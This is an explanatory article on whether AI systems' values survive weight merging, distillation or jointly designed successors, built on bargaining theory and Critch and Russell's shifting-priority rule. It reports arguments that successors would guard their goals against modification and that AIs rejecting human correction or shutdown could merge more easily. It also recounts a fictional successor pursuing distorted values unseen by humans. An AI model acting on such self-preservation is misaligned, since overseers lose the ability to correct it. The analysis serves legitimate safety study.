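# Value stability when AI systems merge, share weights or jointly design successors

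## How AI systems can combine, and what it means for their values to survive

Engineers already combine language models into one by averaging their numerical weights or by training a new model to imitate several older ones. Some writers on advanced AI expect future AIs with different goals to merge by agreement, because they may lose less by merging than by competing. The question of value stability is whether the resulting system pursues the earlier systems' goals, and whether it keeps doing so.

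A contributor is an AI system whose goals or habits go into a combination, and the combined system is the single system that comes out. A successor is a new system that contributors design or train and that takes over their work or resources. "Goal" is a strong word for what present language models have, so much of the evidence concerns dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. An observer can measure a disposition without deciding whether a goal causes it.

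### Arithmetic on network weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its network weights are the learned numbers in that series. For example, a toy network that turns any x into 3x has one weight, 3. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on narrower material, such as training a general model on medical questions.

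An adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), achieves a similar effect by training far fewer numbers. The developer freezes the base model and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of network weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter might consist of two thin tables with about 65,000 numbers between them. The computer multiplies these two tables together and adds the result to the original table.

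Model merging combines the weights of several networks into one model by arithmetic, without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the methods, the simplest of which takes a plain average of the weights at each position. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and the Thai language, gives an equivalent recipe, which adds a fraction of each contributor's changes to the base model they all share. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in one fine-tuned contributor and 0.40 in another. The changes are +0.20 and −0.10, and adding half of each to the base gives 0.55, which is also the average of 0.70 and 0.40.

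Averaging two models' weights works much better when the models share a base. Shuffling the units within a layer of a network doesn't change its output, as long as each unit's connections move with it. A network with L such layers of n units each has (n!)^L arrangements that compute the same output, so even two layers of three units have 36. Two networks that began from different random numbers will almost certainly have settled into different arrangements. One may have a unit that responds to cats where the other has a unit that responds to dogs, and averaging them garbles both. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep the base's arrangement. Their weights also stay close together, which helps because Song and Zheng's bound on how far the averaged model's error can exceed the mean error of the two models grows with the square of the distance between them.

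Some kinds of merging are already routine. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the base version of NVIDIA's model used for later training was a merge of the model's own recent checkpoints, which are saved states from a single training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging another language model's last six checkpoints before release. In both cases, the merged checkpoints differed little from one another. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) comes closer to combining distinct models, using an equal average of two "expert" models with complementary behaviour. The merged model beat both parents on two benchmarks, landed between them on a third and fell slightly below the better parent on a fourth. All these results concern skill, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of which parent's dispositions the merged model kept.

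Merging AIs that were developed separately is still mostly hypothetical. Combining weights position by position is meaningless when two networks have different architectures, as models from rival companies usually do. An undated essay, *coasean economics of agent swarms*, describes a milder hypothetical version in which each user has an agent that keeps learning on its own, and the developer repeatedly merges the agents and lets them diverge again.

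### One shared set of network weights

AI systems can also share a single set of weights from the start, instead of averaging finished models. Every popular chatbot already does this in a weak sense, since thousands of copies run at once from the same weights. The copies become more than duplicates when the shared weights are updated with what each copy encounters.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, works this way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version of its model. It turns the users' reactions into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the network's weights, then checks the new version for regressions and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the model a programmer uses in the evening may already have been trained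 on other people's sessions from that morning.

Many participants can train a model together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards on home internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. The software split the model into seven consecutive stages. Each working node held one stage, and nodes with the same stage stayed in sync by averaging a small fraction of the numbers they held from time to time. No participant ever had the whole model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a training run for a larger model, with 72 billion weights, that also took place over the internet and was open to participants who had no reason to trust one another.

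Such projects show that many parties can train one model, but it is easy to read too much into them. The people who joined Agora supplied hardware, and none of them contributed a distinct set of values. Every node trained towards the same objective on the same public text collection, and a gatekeeping program checked that newcomers were running the approved software. A shared model that several AIs with different goals each try to train in their own direction is still hypothetical.

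### Designing or teaching a successor

The contributors may instead leave their own network weights unchanged and produce a new system. Today's nearest equivalent is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent as the next word after "The capital of France is", training pushes the student's probability towards 97 per cent too. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) distinguishes ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from text the teacher wrote, from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The on-policy method therefore corrects the student's own mistakes. Distillation is routine, and some recent models, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), have had more than one teacher. Merging and distillation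 can also be combined, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) proposes starting the student as a merge of its teachers.

In all of these cases, human engineers choose the teachers and the lessons. A more ambitious idea is that AIs would make these choices themselves and bargain over the result. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs could build a third to pursue a blend of their goals and give it everything they own. The entry *value handshakes* on the forum LessWrong quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they replace themselves with an agreed "child" that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

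A deal of this kind is a value-merging agreement, which is hypothetical, and the obstacle is partly technical. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the next few years, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a joint successor named Consensus-1. *AI 2027* describes building a system to carry out such a compromise as "impossible today". An AI that wants a successor to share its aims has to solve the same problem that human developers face with AI. elifland and niplav call this problem "successor alignment" in their piece of the same name.

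### Utility functions, and two meanings of "weight"

The theory of such bargains uses two ideas from economics. The first is the utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice, whose utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. Bob has the same utility function for his own share.

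An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no party can do better without another doing worse. Halving the cake is Pareto optimal, and so is giving it all to Alice, even though that looks unfair. Giving each of them a quarter and throwing the rest away is not, assuming that both prefer a half to a quarter.

Many arrangements are Pareto optimal, so a robot that divides the cake for both Alice and Bob needs a way to choose. The standard method is to multiply each person's utility by a coefficient and add the results. Let Alice's coefficient be r and Bob's 1 − r. Halving the cake then scores 20 whatever r is, while giving it all to Alice scores 30r and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives Bob everything when r is below one-third, halves the cake when r is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice everything when r is above two-thirds.

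Critch and Russell use "weights" for the coefficients that a compromise goal gives to its contributors' utility functions, and Dai likewise writes of a "weighted average" of utility functions. Machine-learning papers use the same word for the learned numbers inside a network. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* uses it in two senses in one passage. The "weight" in the heading "Model Weight Merging" is a learned number, while a "weighted update" is one multiplied by mixing coefficients. In this report, "priority" means the coefficient on a contributor's utility function, and "network weights" means the learned numbers.

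A network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights, so merging two models with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 does not by itself give their goals priorities of 0.6 and 0.4. The merged model can behave in ways that no blend of the goals would.

### Inheritance, persistence and predictability

Asking whether the values survived involves several questions that can have different answers. Inheritance is how far a contributor's goals or dispositions appear in the combined system. Persistence is how far the combined system's goals stay the same after it forms. Predictability is how well an outside observer, usually a human, can tell what the combined system will do.

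A very small example shows the difference between the first two. Imagine two networks that score plans by how many paperclips and staples each plan would produce. Each network multiplies the number of paperclips by two network weights, then adds the number of staples. The weights are 2 and 2 in contributor A, and −2 and −2 in contributor B. The minus signs cancel, so both networks score every plan as four times the paperclips plus the staples, which means they have the same goal.

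Averaging the two systems sets both network weights to 0, so the combined system scores plans by staples alone. It would give up a million paperclips for one staple, which neither original system would do. Yet its new goal is stable. Left alone, it will rank plans by staples for as long as it runs. Ordinary training cannot bring the paperclips back either, because it changes each network weight by an amount proportional to the other, and both are zero.

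The case is contrived, because contributors fine-tuned from one base seldom sit in such mirror-image positions. That is a large part of why engineers insist on a common base. Still, it shows that a merged model's values can persist without having been inherited from its parents. A developer who tests the model in January and again in June and finds no change has learned nothing about whether it resembles them.

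Predictability is separate from inheritance and persistence. Anyone can read the staple-counter's goal from its handful of numbers. The same goal spread across a billion network weights would be just as stable, but nobody could currently simply read it from them. *AI 2027* tells a story in which predictability is the only problem. Consensus-1 "inherits the distorted values of both parents" and pursues them steadily, while most humans believe that AI alignment has been solved. Fiction can't show that this is likely, only that it is coherent for inheritance and persistence to both be high while humans have no idea what is coming.

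The designers may be unsure as well. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, describes three AIs that are "not entirely confident" that they have built their bargain into the successor's goals. Conversely, a combined system can lack persistence yet be easy to forecast, as when its builders announce that priority will pass from one contributor to the other on a certain date.

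### Three views of the combined system

One view is that AIs that merge will settle on a single utility function with fixed priorities, and that the combined system will then have no reason to depart from it. A second view, which Critch and Russell support with a theorem, is that contributors with different beliefs each expect to do better if priority shifts over time towards whoever's predictions come true. A third view is that real AI systems have entangled dispositions and no utility function that anyone could extract, so what survives depends on how the systems are combined, and researchers have to measure it.

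The fixed and shifting views share most of their mathematics but differ in what they assume about the contributors' beliefs. In Critch and Russell's result, priorities stay fixed if the contributors agree on how likely each outcome is, and shift if they disagree. The rule for shifting them can still be constant from the start, so whether the shifting view describes unstable values depends partly on whether one looks at the rule or at which contributors it currently favours.

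The no-clean-goals view rejects the other two views' assumption that each contributor has a definite goal. *AI 2027* offers some support for both positions. Its most advanced American AI at first has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics", and only later understands its own workings well enough to untangle them. Much of the disagreement between the no-clean-goals view and its rivals is about whether such untangling is possible and how long it would take.

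The views also differ on what a human would need to know to predict the outcome. If the compromise is fixed, knowing its terms and having some assurance that the successor follows them would help a great deal. If the compromise shifts, the human would also need to know what each contributor believed at the start and what has happened since. If there are no clean goals, there are no terms to learn, and the human has to rely on testing how the combined system behaves.

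## The view that merged AIs pursue a fixed compromise goal

The fixed view grew out of a comparison with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids part of this but adds agency costs, the continuing expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai proposed a jointly built third AI to avoid that expense. The two AIs would only need to check during construction that it would maximise the agreed weighted average of their utility functions, and nobody would need to supervise it afterwards.

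Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one. Minds that couldn't merge might each rewrite their own goals to match a common compromise, perhaps with a trusted third party checking the rewrites. That process could stall once only two groups remained, because there would be no outsider to check them. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* treats merging as one way for AIs to coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale.

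Rival AIs that want a deal have to choose one of many Pareto optimal arrangements (bargaining) and stop each other from cheating (enforcement). Defenders of the fixed-goal view tend to concede that bargaining is hard, partly because nobody has a good general way to tell a fair demand from extortion. They are more hopeful about enforcement, and a joint successor is the simplest form of it. The AIs could build the successor at a site they both monitor, gradually move their resources to it and then shut themselves down, which would leave them nothing to cheat with. This assumes that AIs can check what goal a successor has, which is an unsolved technical problem.

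### Harsanyi's theorem

The reason for adding utilities rather than combining them in some other way comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out its assumptions. Each party's preferences must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. A party can compare any two gambles, never ranks gambles in a circle, and keeps the same preference between two gambles when the same chance of a third is mixed into both. A more technical axiom rules out outcomes so good or bad that no chance of them, however small, could be worth trading. The group's preferences must obey the same axioms. Finally, if every party rates one gamble at least as highly as another, the group must too, and if any party rates it strictly higher, so must the group. This condition is called ex-ante Pareto because it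 applies before anyone knows how the gambles turn out.

If all this holds, and everyone agrees on the probabilities, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions.

In the example Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use for their proof, Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and a coconut is the worst thing either can get. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. In both gambles, Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an apple and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry, so neither has a reason to prefer one gamble to the other. Ex-ante Pareto then requires the group to be indifferent too.

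We can set the group's utility for two coconuts at 0. The gamble where they win or lose together then has half the utility of satisfying both. The gamble where only one wins has half the utility of satisfying Ann alone plus half that of satisfying Bob alone. The two gambles are equally good, so the utility of satisfying both is the sum of the utilities of satisfying each alone. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group has to rank gambles as Ann does, so its utility for her fruit equals her own utility times a constant, which is Ann's priority.

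Someone who dislikes inequality might reject the step with the coin toss and prefer the gamble in which Ann and Bob share the same fate. Some philosophers reject ex-ante Pareto for similar reasons. The objection seems weaker for AIs designing a successor, because an AI that values only paperclips does not care whether an AI that values staples does equally well.

A different worry is that the theorem assumes the group already has a utility function, which is close to the fixed view's conclusion. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post, credits Stuart Armstrong with a version that drops this assumption, and Critch and Russell prove much the same result for a jointly built agent. Their argument is geometric. Each policy the agent could follow is a point on a chart, with one contributor's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two policies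 can produce any point on the straight line between them, so the achievable points form a solid shape with no dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper-right edge of this shape, and a straight line can be drawn through it that has the whole shape on one side. Some weighted sum of the two utilities is constant along that line, and no achievable policy has a higher sum. The slope of the line gives the priorities.

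The contributors will therefore choose a policy that maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as long as they reject any policy that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. They don't have to start out wanting to maximise a sum. The weights can stay fixed for the successor's whole life if the contributors share the same beliefs, but not if they disagree about probabilities. The argument also applies only if each contributor has a utility function, which the no-clean-goals view denies.

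The result still holds approximately if the successor's design is imperfect. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision-maker that maximises expected utility but sometimes goes against a unanimous preference. If it never rates the unanimously favoured option more than 4 points below the alternative on its own scale, its utility function lies within 2 points of some weighted sum of the individual utilities for every outcome. In general, the gap is at most half the largest violation. By this measure, a slightly flawed merger would still produce a goal close to a proper compromise.

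### One unit of resources, two products

Two AIs have one unit of resources to divide. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Suppose each values its product linearly, so that twice as much is exactly twice as good. If x is the share of resources that goes to paperclips and w is the paperclip AI's priority, the successor maximises wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). Moving resources from staples to paperclips adds w per unit to this sum and subtracts 1 − w, so the successor makes only staples if w is 0.49 and only paperclips if w is 0.51.

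The AIs may well have agreed to share the unit, but sharing is optimal only when w is exactly 0.5. The sum is then 0.5 however the unit is divided, so the successor has no reason to choose 60–40 over 90–10, or over making only staples. If the AIs agreed on 60–40, they have to write that split into the successor's design, because the compromise goal does not specify it.

The split of resources changes gradually with the weight w if each AI's utility is the square root of the amount it gets. The first tenth of the resources is then worth about six times as much to either AI as the last tenth. The successor shifts resources until a little more of either product would add equally to the weighted sum. This happens when w/√x = (1 − w)/√(1 − x), so x = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²).

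| Paperclip AI's priority | Share for paperclips, linear utility | Share for paperclips, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.50 | any share | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 99% |

Linear utilities make the upper-right edge of the geometric chart a straight line, so a small change in the priorities can move the best point from one end to the other. With square-root utilities, the edge is a quarter of a circle and the same change moves the best point only slightly, though a priority of 0.6 still doesn't mean 60 per cent of the resources. The standard thought experiment about an AI that simply counts paperclips is the linear case, where a fixed weighted sum is worst at expressing a compromise.

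*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a harder case. Each of two AIs gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe is turned into the product it wants to make, and 0 otherwise. No split satisfies both AIs, and an equal split satisfies neither. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a 50–50 chance of achieving their goals, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss between two results to the better of the two. Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

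One repair is to toss the coin before building the successor. The AIs give up their power, a lottery they both trust picks one of the goals, and they then build an ordinary maximiser with that one fixed goal. This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because some pair of priorities makes the two goals tie, and a lottery between tied options is as good as either of them. If paperclips have a 90 per cent chance of success and staples 80 per cent, priorities of 8/17 and 9/17 make them tie. The toss has to come first because a successor built with those priorities would pursue paperclips outright if it raised its estimate for paperclips to 91 per cent before the toss.

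Under this arrangement, the combined system takes its whole goal from one contributor and nothing from the other, even though both got a fair deal. If the successor cared only about staples, a human couldn't tell from its goal whether the paperclip AI had been defeated in a war or had agreed to a coin toss and lost.

### Priorities need a common scale

All the figures above assume that the two AIs measure utility in the same units. *comparing utilities*, a forum post with long excerpts from an essay by Abram Demski, explains why they share no natural unit. Suppose an agent prefers C to B and B to A. We can build its utility function by assigning 0 to A and 1 to C, then finding the gamble between A and C that the agent considers exactly as good as B. If that gamble gives an even chance of each, B gets 0.5. But the 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Assigning 20 to A and 30 to C, which makes B 25, describes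 the same choices.

A priority therefore means nothing until the parties agree on a scale. In the linear example, if the staple AI states its utility in units a tenth the size, all its numbers become ten times as large. Even if the paperclip AI has a priority of 0.9, the sum is now 0.9x + 0.1 × 10(1 − x), or 1 − 0.1x, and the successor makes only staples, although the staple AI cares no more about staples than before. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* criticizes plain sums of utility in general because any player can manipulate them by rescaling.

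One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, as the paperclip example did implicitly. Demski points out that this invites another kind of manipulation, in which an AI rates everything above some threshold as perfect and everything below it as worthless. The AI's real preferences may be milder, but exaggerating them pulls the group's choice in its favour. Dividing each utility function by a measure of its spread penalises this exaggeration, although the known guarantee that AIs will report honestly holds only if they all agree on how likely the outcomes are.

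The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule in 1950 that avoids choosing a scale directly. For every possible deal, it multiplies together each party's gain over what that party would get if talks failed, then picks the deal with the largest product. If the staple AI inflates its numbers tenfold, every product grows tenfold and the same deal wins. As *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes, dividing each utility by the player's maximum first doesn't change the result either. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that ignores such rescaling, is Pareto optimal, treats the parties symmetrically and gives the same answer when someone deletes an option it wouldn't have picked.

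For example, suppose the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a quarter of the resources. With linear utilities, its fallback is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the staple AI's is 0.30. If x is the paperclip AI's share, Nash's rule maximises (x − 0.45)(0.70 − x), which gives x = 0.575. Each AI gets 0.125 more than it would expect from a war. The paperclip AI's military advantage increases its share, but both priorities are 0.5, because sharing is optimal only at that value. With square-root utilities, the same assumptions about war give paperclips about 59 per cent of the resources and a priority of about 0.54. An observer who knew only the priorities would badly misjudge the AIs' relative bargaining power.

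Because the compromise depends on a fallback, an AI can also improve its terms by making the fallback worse for the other party, for instance by acquiring a weapon that it would rather not use. The resulting goal may be stable and still favor whichever party made the most convincing threat.

### Why the successor would keep its goal

A compromise goal is useful to the contributors only if it lasts. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that values winning chess games and would resist an update that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise concludes that a paperclip-maximising AI would by default want to stop anyone tampering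 with its final goals.

The argument applies unchanged to a compromise goal. The successor with square-root utilities and a paperclip priority of 0.6 does best by giving paperclips 69 per cent of the resources, which scores 0.72 on the agreed sum. If it raised the priority to 0.9, it would later give paperclips 99 per cent, and the agreed sum, which it uses to judge the change, would fall to 0.64. Shifting the priority towards staples would also lower the sum, so the successor has no more reason to favour paperclips further than to favour staples further.

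*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the general claim. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops pursuing it. If this is right, rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The successor's goal could still be stable if its builders designed it to score every action, including edits to itself, by the goal it has when it chooses. It would then reject raising the priority to 0.9, which scores 0.64, when another action scores 0.72. But the paper does leave defenders of the fixed-goal view with more to prove, because builders would have to engineer this stability and couldn't assume that every intelligent system will have it.

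Omohundro also allows for exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one would accept a changed goal that keeps part of the original rather than be destroyed. Value-merging agreements rely on the second exception, because each contributor gives up its old goal only because that goal would fare worse without a deal. The successor may later face the same choice. If a successor with priorities of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples met an equally powerful AI that wanted thumbtacks, the two might merge with priorities of 0.3 for paperclips, 0.2 for staples and 0.5 for thumbtacks. The ratio of paperclips to staples would still be three to two, but half of the total priority would go to thumbtacks, a goal that neither original contributor had.

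A goal that persists in this way is bad for human control. Dai's 2019 post argues that an AI which lets humans shut it down or change how it works would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't, or with one that accepts correction on different terms, because the other AI would be trading its resources for a goal that somebody else could later rewrite. AIs that reject correction might then have a competitive advantage because they can merge.

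### What an observer could forecast

A human who knew the utility functions, the scale and the priorities could work out the successor's plan, much as in the table, without following the successor's reasoning. This is an attraction of the fixed view, because the observer could forecast in outline what a far more intelligent successor would do. The precision of the forecast depends on the shape of the utilities. An error of 0.02 in the priority can shift the paperclip share by four percentage points in the square-root case, but can turn a universe of staples into one of paperclips in the linear case.

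The observer also needs to know what the successor can do. Suppose the two AIs have one unit of resources and linear utilities, and both see a 50 per cent chance that a new machine will double the number of paperclips per unit. Splitting the resources equally whatever happens gives the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.75 and the staple AI 0.5. They can improve on this by building a successor that gives paperclips a priority of 0.4 and staples 0.6. Without the machine, the resources are worth 0.4 to the successor as paperclips and 0.6 as staples, so it makes only staples. With the machine, the paperclips are worth 0.8, so it makes only paperclips. This raises the paperclip AI's expected utility to 1 and leaves the staple AI's at 0.5. The successor's goal is the same in both cases, but an observer who didn't know about the machine would think it had changed.

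The problem is worse if the AIs don't expect the machine either. Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that bargaining rules such as Nash's can imply different priorities for different sets of options, so no single weighted sum will always reproduce their results. Two AIs that expected no machine, and would get nothing without a deal, would split the resources equally, with priorities of 0.5 each. If the machine then arrived, a successor that maximised the weighted sum would put everything into paperclips, whereas bargaining again under Nash's rule would still give each product half the resources. The solution proposed in the same discussion is for the AIs to bargain at the outset over complete policies that cover every set of options they think might arise. Fixed priorities are then enough, except in ties, but the AIs have to foresee a great deal.

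An observer may also be able to infer the parties' priorities from what the successor does. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* describes how to recover each party's priority from a Pareto optimal outcome, using the geometry of the achievable utilities. With square-root utilities, a successor that devotes 69 per cent of its resources to paperclips must have a paperclip priority of 0.6, and the observer could use this to forecast its next decision. With linear utilities, the observer learns much less from a successor that makes only staples, because any paperclip priority from 0 up to 0.5 would produce the same behaviour.

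## The view that the compromise shifts as events unfold

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. AIs that different companies trained on different data may not agree, and parties who disagree about a fact can bet on it. In Critch and Russell's example, two people disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't affect either person's plans, but once they have bet $100 on it, whoever holds the stakes needs the answer to know whom to pay. A jointly built AI can settle similar bets among its contributors by giving more priority to the winner's values instead of paying money.

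### A bet on the colour of a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob have a robot that divides a cake between them, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. They disagree about what colour the cake will be, though neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither has changed their mind.

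Halving the cake gives both of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same by his own forecast, so both prefer the bet. An outsider with no say in the decision who thought the two colours equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each person and advise against it.

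No robot with fixed priorities can follow this policy. Such a robot makes the same choice whatever the colour, unless Alice's priority is exactly one-third or two-thirds. At those values two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to pick one. At one-third, the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice still expects at most 20. Likewise, Bob expects at most 20 when Alice's priority is two-thirds. Every fixed priority therefore leaves at least one of them well short of 27.

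### Priority follows prediction

Critch and Russell prove a general rule for agents that act over a limited number of steps. Let w₁ and w₂ be the priorities that two parties agree on at the start. At each step, a Pareto optimal agent picks the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | do a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | do a) · E₂[U₂]

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far and a is everything it has done. P₁(o | do a) is the probability the first party assigned, at the start, to those observations if the agent took those actions. The "do" means that a party gets credit for predicting how the world responds, but not for predicting the agent's own choices. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party would expect from the action under consideration, given its own beliefs. The second half of the formula has the same terms for the second party. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it obeys this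 rule for some pair of starting priorities.

If Alice and Bob start with equal priorities, a red cake multiplies Alice's priority by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the priorities become 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's priority is now above two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake, as the bet requires.

The proof treats the disagreement between two parties as the uncertainty of one agent. In this agent's problem, a hidden coin is tossed before the agent starts, landing heads with probability w₁ and tails with probability w₂. On heads, the world works as the first party believes, and the first party's utility function determines the agent's score. On tails, the second party's beliefs and utility function apply instead. A policy's expected score is then w₁ times the first party's expected utility plus w₂ times the second party's. The geometric argument for weighted sums still works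 when each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. A policy is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for the coin problem, for some w₁ and w₂.

An agent that wants a high score in the coin problem has to guess how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the odds of heads are the starting odds multiplied by P₁/P₂, and these odds are the shifting priorities. In Harsanyi's case, the two parties have the same beliefs, so P₁ always equals P₂, the observations carry no information about the coin, and the priorities stay where they began.

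The rule also requires the agent to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, which matters even before the agent observes anything. Dai illustrated the problem in 2008 with two AIs that find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try its own and expect 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and spend the money elsewhere. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a merged AI that spent each contributor's dollar for that contributor's benefit would try both combinations.

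### How an early loser fades

Small disagreements can have no effect at first and a large one later. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 60% likely to be red and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. A red cake raises Alice's odds from 1:1 to only 1.5:1, a priority of 0.6, so the robot still halves the cake. Neither would prefer a bet for the whole cake, because it would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, less than a certain half.

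Now suppose the robot also observes the icing. Alice is 60 per cent sure it will be white and Bob is 60 per cent sure it will be yellow, independently of the cake's colour. If Alice is right about both colours, her odds rise to 2.25 to 1, her priority passes two-thirds and she gets the whole cake. If each of them is right once, their priorities are equal again and the robot halves the cake. Both expect 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from always halving.

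The multiplication continues as long as the agent observes things the parties disagree about. In the table, Alice's lead is the number of 60–40 observations that have favored her minus the number that have favored Bob. The last column replaces the cake with a unit of resources that the agent can divide freely between two parties with square-root utilities.

| Alice's lead | Alice's odds | Alice's priority | Who gets the cake | Bob's share of resources |
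|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | half each | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | half each | 31% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | Alice | 16% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | Alice | 1.7% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98% | Alice | 0.03% |

If Alice's 60 per cent forecasts are accurate, a hundred observations will give her a lead of about 20 and odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Bob could recover only by winning back the whole lead. He agreed to this because he expected Alice to lose influence.

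Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found a similar pattern in markets. In any Pareto optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives depends entirely on their beliefs and their discount factor, which is how much they value the future relative to the present. Their other tastes can affect survival only when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot insure against or bet on every outcome. By analogy, a combined system might end up making only paperclips because the paperclip AI was better at forecasting, regardless of whether paperclips are worth making.

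Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule on a grid with two goal squares. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that ice makes moves go wrong 20 per cent of the time. In a world without ice, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first party's belief by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiply them by about six.

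In the icy world, the first move went wrong. The first party had assigned this zero probability, so its priority fell to zero. Because priorities are updated by multiplication, no later success could raise it again. A contributor that is certain of something false can therefore lose all its priority in one step.

The experiment demonstrates the rule in a very simple case. In the conference's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one referee asked for tests in other environments. Another pointed out that the agent receives both parties' models in advance and learns nothing by trial and error.

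### A stable rule with a changing beneficiary

The combined system has no reason to abandon this rule. In the coin problem it is an ordinary agent maximising expected utility, with an unusual kind of uncertainty. Before looking at the cake, the robot would refuse to freeze the priorities at 0.5, because doing so would lower its expected score from 27 to 20. After seeing a red cake, it would also refuse to return to equal priorities, because it would then halve the cake, which scores 20 by its current reckoning, while giving everything to Alice scores 27. Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its utility function applies here to the rule for shifting priorities.

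The system's behavior can still change completely. A developer who tested it in January might find it serving both contributors, and in June might find it serving only one. Its goal would seem to have drifted, although it had followed the same instructions throughout. The system inherited both contributors' goals, but one of those goals may soon have almost no effect on what it does.

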